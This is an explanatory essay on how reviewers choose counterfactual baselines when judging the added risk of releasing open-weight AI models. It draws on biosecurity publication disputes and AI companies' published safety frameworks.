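# Counterfactual baselines in dual-use risk assessment of open-weight AI models

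## What a counterfactual baseline is and how it changes a verdict

A counterfactual baseline is the state of the world without a given decision, against which a reviewer measures that decision's effects. In AI governance, the decision is often whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any input. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. Before that happens, the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator may want to know how much danger the release would add, chiefly through help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The added danger is the difference between the risk with the release and the risk under the baseline. That baseline may be the internet before capable AI, the open models that people can already download, or the same model kept behind a monitored service. Reviewers who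 agree on every test result can still reach opposite verdicts if they use different baselines.

### What changes when weights become public

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights and offers access through a service it controls, such as a chat application or an interface for other programs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released without restrictions along with their training data and code. For a risk review, the important distinction is whether outsiders can download the weights. People often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and code.

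Open weights let researchers study a model directly, small developers adapt it to a minority language or to medical notes, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But many of the model's abilities are dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate purposes and for causing serious harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins.

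Open release differs from closed release partly because nobody can reverse it. A company that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but once it has released them it cannot recall them. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Hosting platforms can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but it doesn't remove the copies already on other people's machines.

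The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor its use. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, tighten its filters, suspend an account or shut the whole service down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that publishing the weights removes all of these options. Users can also strip out the refusals that the developer trained into the model. If reviewers mistakenly approve a closed model, the damage continues until somebody notices and acts, whereas the damage from an open model continues for as long as the copies remain useful to an attacker. Nearly all the protection for an open model therefore has to come from the review before release.

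### Marginal risk, total risk and the choice of baseline

Risk here means the likelihood and severity of harm taken together. If R stands for that quantity, then

marginal risk = R(with release) − R(baseline).

Total risk, or absolute risk, is R(with release) with nothing subtracted. A 2024 framework for judging open models, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, is based on subtracting the counterfactual baseline from total risk, and most developers now use some version of it.

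Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, argue that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence from which to estimate their absolute probability. An experimenter can give one group of people a model, withhold it from another, and compare their work on the same task without knowing how many would-be attackers exist. The improvement from using the model is called its uplift. Uplift is evidence about marginal risk but is not the same thing, because a better score on a task leads to additional harm only if someone with bad intentions uses the model and the rest of their plan works.

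The subtraction also matches an ordinary idea of responsibility. Koessler and colleagues borrow the "but-for" test from law, under which releasing a model did not cause a harm that would have occurred without it. The test seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the attacker would have had in the model's place. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined marginal risk by comparison with "existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies". That description covers a search engine, last year's downloadable model, and a chatbot whose owner bans suspicious users.

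Three baselines dominate the dispute.

A **fixed baseline** is tied to a past date, usually before capable AI models, and its contents stay the same while AI improves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls it "pre-AI" and gives 2023-level technology as an example. The label is a little loose, since Williams and colleagues mention a baseline of the AI models available in 2023.

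A **moving baseline** (or "post-AI" baseline) includes the most capable models available at the time of review, so it changes whenever someone publishes a stronger model. The same model may fail a test in January and pass the same test in December because another developer has published a similar one.

In a **controlled-access baseline**, the same model is available only through a monitored service or to vetted users. Open release is then compared with a more cautious release, and Tse and colleagues think the choice between release channels is often the relevant question. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners for testing, then offered wider access through a service, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. This baseline still carries risk because people also misuse hosted models.

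Reviewers also compare a model with human experts or with the developer's previous model. The comparison with experts helps to interpret a score, but it does not show what an attacker lacks, because most attackers cannot consult a leading virologist. The comparison with the previous model shows how fast the developer is progressing. But if that model was available only as a hosted service, the comparison mixes the gain in ability with the loss of control that comes from releasing the weights.

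*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations lack a shared baseline. In the company policies that Williams and colleagues collected, for example, Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools "such as internet search", while Microsoft also counts the open-weight models currently available. A principle in European transport regulation resembles the moving baseline. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The analogy is imperfect because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open model adds to those already in circulation.

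### The steps of a review

A review begins with a threat scenario, an account of who attacks what and by which route. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build each scenario from four quantities: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success depends on a chain of steps that must all go right. Most tests of the model cover little of the scenario, since they bear only on the chance of success at one or two steps. The scenario also needs a time limit. Koessler and colleagues observe that a twelve-month limit would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

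To interpret an uplift figure, readers also need to know which actor it describes, because a model that greatly helps a novice may add little for a state laboratory. Zhang proposes describing the actor by six attributes (technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time) before any testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Choosing an actor is harder for an open release, which reaches every kind of actor at once. Tse and colleagues add that these groups help one another, for example when a skilled team removes a model's safeguards and republishes the altered version for people who couldn't have done it themselves. A review that considers only a novice using the model as published would miss this.

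The capability test may be an automated set of questions, an attempt by experts to draw out dangerous help, or an uplift trial with human participants. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a release look safer than it is. It can make sense to test a closed model as users will encounter it, with its filters on. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want testers to measure what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do after modifying its weights.

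The tester then needs a result for the same actor and task under the baseline. "What is already available" is too vague to test, so someone has to draw up a reference set of named models, tools and information sources to represent the baseline. Leaving the strongest existing model out of the set, or testing it with less effort than the new model, inflates the apparent increase.

The acceptance margin is the largest increase over the baseline that the reviewer will accept. Koessler and colleagues suggest that such a limit might cap, in percentage points, the rise in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage. They want companies to set their limits in advance, because a company that already knows its result has a strong incentive to find it acceptable. They acknowledge in a footnote that the baseline risk must be estimated first. The reviewer therefore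 estimates the baseline, then writes down the margin, and only then looks at what the new model adds.

The final step is the decision, which need not be a plain yes or no. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Green permits full release, yellow calls for staged or vetted access, and red suspends the release. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend treating them as one consideration among several.

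### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are fictional. Suppose reviewers have agreed on one scenario and one type of actor, and have trustworthy figures for the chance that an attempt succeeds. With the new model's weights, the actor succeeds 5.5% of the time. The acceptance margin is 1 percentage point.

| Baseline | What the actor has | Chance of success | Increase with open release | Verdict |
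|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ordinary resources | 2.0% | +3.5 points | Fails |
| Controlled-access | The new model as a guarded hosted service | 2.5% | +3.0 points | Fails |
| Moving | The best existing open model | 5.0% | +0.5 points | Passes |

All sides accept the 5.5% figure, so repeating the test with more participants would not resolve their disagreement. The margin also affects the verdicts, but less than one might expect, since any margin from 0.5 points to just under 3.0 gives the same pattern. The release would fail against all three baselines only if the margin were below 0.5 points, and would pass against all three only if it were 3.5 points or more.

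The 2.5% figure in the controlled-access row assumes that an attacker uses only the hosted model and ordinary resources. But an attacker could also download the best existing open model, which would raise the chance of success to 5.0%. Using another available model when the one under review is withheld is called substitution. Let *s* be the share of attackers who would substitute, and assume that all attackers would use the new weights if they could. Without the release, the average chance of success is 5.0*s* + 2.5(1 − *s*) percent, so the release adds 3.0 − 2.5*s* points. This is 3.0 points if no attackers substitute and 0.5 if they all do. The release meets the margin only if at least 80% of attackers would substitute, so part of the disagreement over baselines is a factual question about how attackers behave.

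The example also treats the chance of success as the whole of R, which works only if the other quantities in the scenario stay constant. If there are 40 attempts over some period, the expected number of successes is 2.0 with the existing open model and 2.2 with the new one, an increase of 0.2. But if the new model is so much easier to use that it draws in ten more attempts, the expected number rises to 2.75. The increase is then 0.75, almost four times as large, but a test of individual performance would not detect the difference because the chance of success per attempt is still 5.5%.

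A reviewer concerned with total risk would ask whether 2.2 (or 2.75) expected successes is tolerable, without subtracting a baseline. Other industries often assess risk this way. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit applies regardless of how safe competitors' aircraft are.

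### Why increases belong in percentage points

The table gives absolute increases, in percentage points. In relative terms, the step from 5.0% to 5.5% is a rise of 10%, and the step from 2.0% to 5.5% is a rise of 175%. Both measures are accurate, but only the absolute one shows how much harm is at stake. Koessler and colleagues point out that if deaths from heart attacks and sharks each rose by 5%, the extra heart attack deaths would be by far the greater loss, because heart attacks kill so many more people to begin with. For example, if heart attacks killed a million people and sharks killed ten, a 5% rise would mean 50,000 more deaths from heart attacks and 0.5 more from sharks.

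The same problem arises if a reviewer states the acceptance margin as a percentage of the baseline. A rule that no release may raise the risk by more than 10% would permit an increase from 5.0% to 5.5% and forbid one from 0.001% to 0.002%, which doubles the risk but adds only one five-hundredth as much. The rule is strictest when the baseline risk is low, and under a moving baseline it permits a larger absolute increase after each release that uses the full margin. An absolute margin at least keeps the permitted increase the same size, although Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can still add up over many releases.

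A margin in percentage points doesn't account for severity. Adding half a point to the chance of a deadly epidemic is much more serious than adding half a point to the chance of a successful bank fraud. Reviewers therefore have to state the harm, the actor and the period that the margin covers, or two of them may both write "1 percentage point" and mean quite different amounts of risk.

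## How biosecurity reviews treat what is already available

Biologists had to judge whether a publication would add to what people could already find out, long before AI developers had to make a similar judgment about weights. In the United States, much of this work fell to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the federal government on research that others could misuse. In 2007, the board wrote a list of questions for researchers and journal reviewers, which appears in *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*. Many of them would fit a review of an AI model: how bad the harm could be, how soon it could come, what skill and equipment it would take, and whether countermeasures exist.

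Two of the questions concern existing availability, which lowers the risk of publication in one case and raises it in the other. The first is whether the information is novel, since reprinting what is already in print should add little risk. The second is whether a wrongdoer would have to combine the information with something else that is already available. If so, publication is more dangerous, because a missing step is most useful to someone who has all the other steps. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare the problem to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. The fact that most of the information is already public is therefore reassuring only if the public material can replace the new information, not if it supplies the other steps.

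The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity wanted restrictions on publication to be a rare exception. In 2005 it had reviewed two manuscripts on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people, and recommended open publication.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–2012

The exception came in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. H5N1 rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but more than half of the patients with confirmed infections had died. Before these experiments, scientists did not know whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

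The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government agreed and began work on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need. The recommendation was not binding, and the journal editors would consider shortened papers only if influenza researchers could get the omitted details.

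Much of what went into these experiments was already public. Both teams used well-known techniques, as the board acknowledged. Lewis and colleagues report that every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had them all. But the combination and the evidence that it worked were not public, and the board thought the details would help someone make such a virus.

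Four months later the board reviewed revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the virus, and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarifications. On risk, the majority's main reason was that the data were "not immediately enabling". The revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and one of the researchers had explained that ferrets infected through the air with the modified virus did not die of it. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that American censorship could damage international cooperation on influenza.

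The six dissenters read the same revised paper by Fouchier and concluded that it would enable misuse in the near term. They also expected less benefit, because viruses in the wild might evolve along a different path and the surveillance systems of the time could not have spotted a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The government sided with the majority. Collins (2012) wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information had clear value for public health and did not appear to enable direct misuse.

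The majority had revised its estimates of what the papers would let a reader do and how much good they might bring. It did not give wider knowledge of the methods since December as a reason, and the baseline for judging marginal risk had hardly changed. The middle course of sharing the details only with vetted people was also in doubt, because officials told the board in March that they had not yet found a way to do it. Anyone who compares open release with controlled access should check that controlled access is feasible.

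NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Venues or Modes of Communication* (2012) tried to draw general guidance from the episode. One reason to consider restricting a paper is that someone could misuse it with little or no additional information and only readily accessible expertise, technology and materials. The board acknowledged that people may disagree about how readily someone could misuse a result, and it took its own 12-to-6 split as a sign that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

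### The horsepox synthesis, 2018

In January 2018, David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. They wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Since smallpox was eradicated, variola has officially survived in only two laboratories.

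The journal had sent the manuscript to a committee of editors and outside experts. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), a critical commentary in a biodefence newsletter, quotes the committee's statement. The committee found no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus", only methods and knowledge that scientists had already used to synthesise other viruses, such as polio. It agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks.

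Evans defended the paper in the same way. "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field," he says in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, adding that many other scientists could have done the work and "don't need blueprints". Even Esvelt (2018), who worried about the publicity, grants in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that the work's feasibility was hardly a secret to anyone familiar with synthetic biology, since researchers had already assembled far larger genomes.

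Critics answered that the committee had confused the parts with the whole. Pandora Report points out that the team had solved several problems particular to this family of viruses, and that poliovirus is far smaller and simpler to make. It also objects to the word "specifically", because the methods carry over directly to variola, as Evans himself had told the World Health Organization his work demonstrated.

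*Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) adds that a published success removes uncertainty, because it shows a group trying to make smallpox that the project can work and how others got past the obstacles. Inglesby quotes the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who said that the horsepox paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". Some virologists saw no major technical advance in it, but Inglesby replies that even if they are right, putting the full instructions into one manuscript was unwise. Esvelt was concerned that news coverage had drawn attention to a connection between synthetic yeast chromosomes and dangerous viruses that few people would have made by themselves. He thinks that even citing or linking to hazardous material that is already public makes it a little easier to find, so his own article leaves out some citations.

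On whether the paper contained anything new, the critics have the better case. A later review, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, recalls that scientists had considered the synthesis of such viruses infeasible until Evans's protocol changed that. How much the paper would help any real attacker is much less clear, because nobody measured it. Nor did the journal publish the committee's deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell what sort of attacker the members had in mind when they called the methods known. (Outsiders who try to audit an AI company's release decision can run into the same difficulty.)

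A reviewer who subtracts existing alternatives from the risk should also subtract them from the benefit. Inglesby reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have been willing to share its own horsepox strain, in which case the vaccine research did not need a synthesized virus. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say that making the virus themselves also gave them commercial freedom, a real benefit but a smaller one than a new vaccine. Insisting that a paper contains nothing new makes it harder to say what the world gains from its publication. After a disputed mousepox experiment in 2001, other scientists at the same Australian institution argued that the result was predictable and that the team therefore should not have attempted the experiment.

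### Available to whom?

Noyce and Evans write that talented scientists do not need a blueprint because the knowledge is already published. This is in some tension with their other claim, that the work is not easy. They say it takes advanced training, "insider knowledge" and infrastructure that few people have, and that the methods section of any modern paper leaves out details that experts take for granted.

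Both claims can be true, of different people. An experienced poxvirus researcher might learn little from the paper, and a novice could not carry out the work it describes. For someone in between, such as a capable molecular biologist who has never worked with these viruses, the earlier literature was public but not yet usable, because it was scattered over decades of articles with no assurance that the pieces would fit together. Endy's remark suggests that even a leading synthetic biologist could learn something from the paper.

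Someone who has instructions may also be unable to follow them because they lack what biologists call tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues treat it as an important barrier to misuse, though perhaps not a permanent one. They also observe that information can substitute for other resources. A clearer procedure may save an attacker money or time, so a reviewer cannot assume that someone who lacked the means before will still lack them with the clearer procedure.

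Their advice depends on who the likely attackers are. If these are few and sophisticated, researchers can share easily discovered information widely, because such attackers probably have it or will soon find it. Publicising even an easy discovery can be risky if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, since many of them would never have made it themselves. No single baseline of "public information" therefore works for every attacker, because the same article may add nothing to what a state laboratory knows but a good deal to what a graduate student knows.

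Treating too much as new can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence. Other laboratories eventually obtained samples and found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues think the secrecy had excluded the people best placed to assess the danger.

### Current American policy

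The American rules of the time did not cover the horsepox work. *Risky Business*, a statement from the non-profit security organisation NTI, explains that they did not apply to privately funded or foreign research, and that horsepox was not on their list of agents either.

The government issued a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The resulting *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* came out in July 2026. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a policy that appears to cover all pathogens instead of a list. Researchers must weigh risks and benefits before they apply for federal money, and an independent committee, not the funding agency, reviews the risky projects. The policy denies federal money to seven kinds of experiment.

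The report's summary of the main points includes no separate test of whether information is already public. An applicant could presumably raise the matter in the risk-benefit assessment, for which agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance. The bans seem to make no exception for public information. One covers reviving extinct pathogens and gives the 1918 influenza virus as an example, although scientists published on its reconstruction two decades ago. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation find the policy's wording vague.

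The bans are weak evidence that AI reviewers should also ignore existing availability. Someone who repeats a published experiment makes a live virus that could escape from the laboratory, and that danger is the same however well known the method is. The danger from a model's weights comes instead from what people do with the model's help, so it still matters what those people could have done without it.

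### From papers to models

Parts of the biosecurity precedent apply easily to open-weight models. Developers cannot recall released weights, just as journals cannot recall a published method. The point about puzzles also applies, since better laboratory tools belong in the baseline but can also make a new model more dangerous if an attacker needs the model's advice to use them.

The question about novelty is less useful for models because they learn largely from text people have already written. A reviewer who asked only whether a model's answers contain unpublished information could approve almost any release. This would repeat the horsepox committee's reasoning on a larger scale. Inglesby's worry about full instructions in one manuscript is stronger for a system that can gather scattered material on request, on any pathogen and many other subjects.

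A paper is also a fixed text, so if its authors left out a step, the reader must work it out or find an expert. Someone using a model can describe what went wrong and ask again, which weakens the barrier that Noyce and Evans relied on. The model still cannot supply hands-on practice, a laboratory or materials. Trials that compare AI with internet search are one way to find out how much of the missing skill a model can put into words.

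The H5N1 reviewers could read both manuscripts in full and identify the details to cut, but reviewers of an AI model can only sample its answers. Once the weights are public, users can also train the model further, so they may be using a version that the reviewers never tested. Scientists can improve on a published method too, but each improvement takes new research.

A need-to-know list is also harder to draw up for a general AI model. The people who needed the H5N1 details were mostly influenza researchers and health officials, whereas a general model may have millions of legitimate users. But far fewer of them need its most hazardous biological abilities, and the list for those abilities might be no longer than the one for H5N1.

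Reviewers of AI models have an advantage over the NSABB because they can directly measure how much a model helps people, using an uplift trial on a harmless task. The NSABB had no measurement of what a reader could do with Fouchier's paper, so its 18 voting members relied on expert judgement, and their vote was split.

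## The case for comparing with models already open to download

Supporters of the moving baseline start from the idea that a developer should judge a decision by what it changes. Suppose a company has trained a model that would help a bioterrorist about as much as one that anyone can already download. If the company withholds the weights, the bioterrorist uses the other model. Nobody is safer, and the people who would have put the new model to good use have to do without it.

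There may be a lot of those people. Microsoft points out that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on an advanced model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. An obvious reply is that they can download the older model too, so the benefit of another release is as small as the risk. (Defenders of the horsepox paper ran into the same problem when they said it contained nothing new.)

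The reply is fair if the new model is nearly a copy of the old one, but models rarely match each other at everything. A new model might be no better at biology than last year's best open model, yet much better at coding or Swahili, or cheap enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Releasing it would then add very little biological risk and a lot of ordinary benefit. A reviewer who compared it with the internet of 2023 would count all the biological help that people can already get from the older model as a risk of the new one.

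The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, gives further reasons not to fix the baseline at a past date. A developer that keeps to a 2023 standard could fall behind others that don't, and the Forum doubts that companies can sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. One could add that a fixed baseline eventually becomes useless for comparing releases, because once every serious model far exceeds it, the reviewer gets the same answer whether a release adds a great deal or nothing. Defenders of fixed baselines may think that answer is right each time. The Forum also sees a danger in updating the baseline, because small increases add up.

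The argument is strongest when a company is deciding how well to guard its weights. A thief gains little by stealing weights that are no better than those anyone can download. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when choosing security measures. They find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

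Open models are also better comparators than closed ones. Williams and colleagues worry that a company cannot reliably judge a competitor's model, because the competitor may keep its safeguards secret or exaggerate its model's performance. But anyone can download an open model and test it with the same tasks and the same effort as the new one. Releasing weights is also permanent. If a developer released weights because a rival's hosted service was badly guarded, the danger from those weights would remain even if the rival repaired its filters the following week.

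None of this works unless the existing model really is as useful to an attacker, and unless attackers would in fact switch to it.

### The framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

This way of judging open models goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. Researchers had already published many warnings about open ones, and the paper set out, in six steps, what they would have to show to support such a warning.

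The analyst starts with threat identification, which means specifying the harm, who would cause it and what resources they have. For example, "fraudsters could use an open model to write personalised phishing emails" is specific enough to investigate, while "open models could help criminals" is too vague.

The next factor is the existing risk, which is how much of this harm occurs without open models. Fraudsters sent convincing emails long before language models could write them, so a model's ability to write one doesn't by itself show that the risk has increased.

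The third step covers existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material. For biological weapons, they would include the checks that some companies make before selling synthetic DNA, which an attacker with a better model still has to get past.

The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what remains after those defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues let the analyst compare open models with closed models or with older technology such as web search, but they did not require a comparison with other open models.

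The analyst then considers the ease of defence, meaning how readily society could respond to any new threat. If filters catch machine-written phishing as easily as the human kind, the added risk may be small even though the emails have become much cheaper to write. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, recommends against very costly security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage if somebody stole one. Google is less hopeful about some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because defences against them are hard to build.

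The last step is to state the uncertainty and assumptions, such as how fast the technology will improve or how quickly attackers will adopt it. Analysts who reach different conclusions can then see whether they disagree about the evidence or about what will happen next.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Most of the studies covered only some of the framework's steps, and the steps covered varied between studies, which helps to explain why researchers had been talking past each other. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models.

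The paper did not claim that open models add no risk. An incomplete study might still have been right about the danger without showing how much of it came from open models. The researchers worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for non-consensual intimate images, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and the defences were weak. The cybersecurity answer applied to the models of early 2024, which were far worse at finding flaws than today's, so any assessment made this way needs a date.

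Developers have since narrowed the framework and changed its purpose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked what open models as a class add to a world without them, whereas a developer using the moving baseline asks what one more model adds to a world that already has many, as reviewers have done for the open-weight models gpt-oss and Inkling. The answers can differ widely. If ten equally capable open models are released one after another, each of the last nine may add almost nothing, although the ten together have changed a great deal. Reviewers using the 2024 framework would attribute that change to open models. Reviewers assessing each model separately might attribute it only to the first, or to none of them if each contributed only a small part of the change.

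### What six companies' policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues examined thirteen AI companies' published safety frameworks, which set out when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained why. Both argued that once another developer has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, their own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may also fear being at a disadvantage, since safeguards take money and time, though none of the frameworks mentions this.

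Most of the six have revised their policies in 2026. The new versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and the Google document already mentioned. OpenAI kept its *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 and added its own *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Amazon's wording below is from the February 2025 text that Williams and colleagues quote.

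| Company | Date of text | Baseline for rating a model's danger | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 and May 2026 | Tools available in 2021 (for help to novices with known biological or chemical threats) | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | For example, the best models of 2023 (for novel biological or chemical weapons) | They may help to justify going ahead, with extra disclosure |
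| Google | April 2026 | A world without generative AI (for misuse) | They may justify lighter safeguards |
| Meta | April 2026 | Existing tools without general-purpose AI, though control groups in uplift studies may use existing AI | Meta tests comparable models and reports the results |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Current tools, including open-weight models | They count in the rating itself |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Not stated |

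OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a second baseline that includes other companies' models to decide what to do about it. Quoting only OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, or only its clause on competitors, could therefore misrepresent its position.

That clause in the *Preparedness Framework* applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. When the second document came out, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the clause presumably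 still applies.

The condition about staying more protective makes sense for a hosted model but is much harder to meet for an open release, because a determined user can remove the safeguards from either model.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. From October 2024, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. Anthropic dropped this clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, but made the reasoning behind it more central.

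The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now says it cannot make such a commitment alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. So the company separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

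If Anthropic defends going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models pose risks anyway, and the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

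Competitors can raise Anthropic's standards too. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it can. It will also delay if it is clearly in the lead and cannot yet make such a case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the institute where Williams and colleagues work, favors honesty about these limits over promises the company would not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

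In September 2025, Google removed a sentence saying that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. But it still makes much the same point by describing some safeguards as far less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them. The April 2026 version also lists other publicly available models as a factor in judging the risk that remains after safeguards. If a similarly capable model has few safeguards, Google thinks the marginal risk of its own release is probably low. For the security of weights, it can be enough for Google to match what others do with similar models, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead of the developer it is responding to. Regardless of what competitors do, Google can also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

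Microsoft comes closest to what supporters of the moving baseline describe. Its February 2026 text still counts the open-weight models currently available. However, capability tests and outside factors, which "then inform" the rating of a model's danger in the 2025 text, only "may also inform" it in the 2026 text. This change may give Microsoft a little more freedom over how much weight to give the comparison. The Amazon text is vaguer because it refers to "existing tools", which may or may not include other AI models.

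None of these clauses sets a numerical acceptance margin. OpenAI requires that the increase not be "meaningful" and Google that it not be "material", and each company decides what its word covers. Comparing a model with a competitor's is also difficult. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold. A company that is unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold will struggle to judge a competitor's, at least if it can't download and test that model.

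Most of the clauses were also written with hosted models in mind. A developer cannot reverse an open release, so it needs better evidence before relying on the same argument.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, used a stricter test than uplift. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta's test depended only on whether the model was necessary, whereas an uplift test measures how much improvement a model provides.

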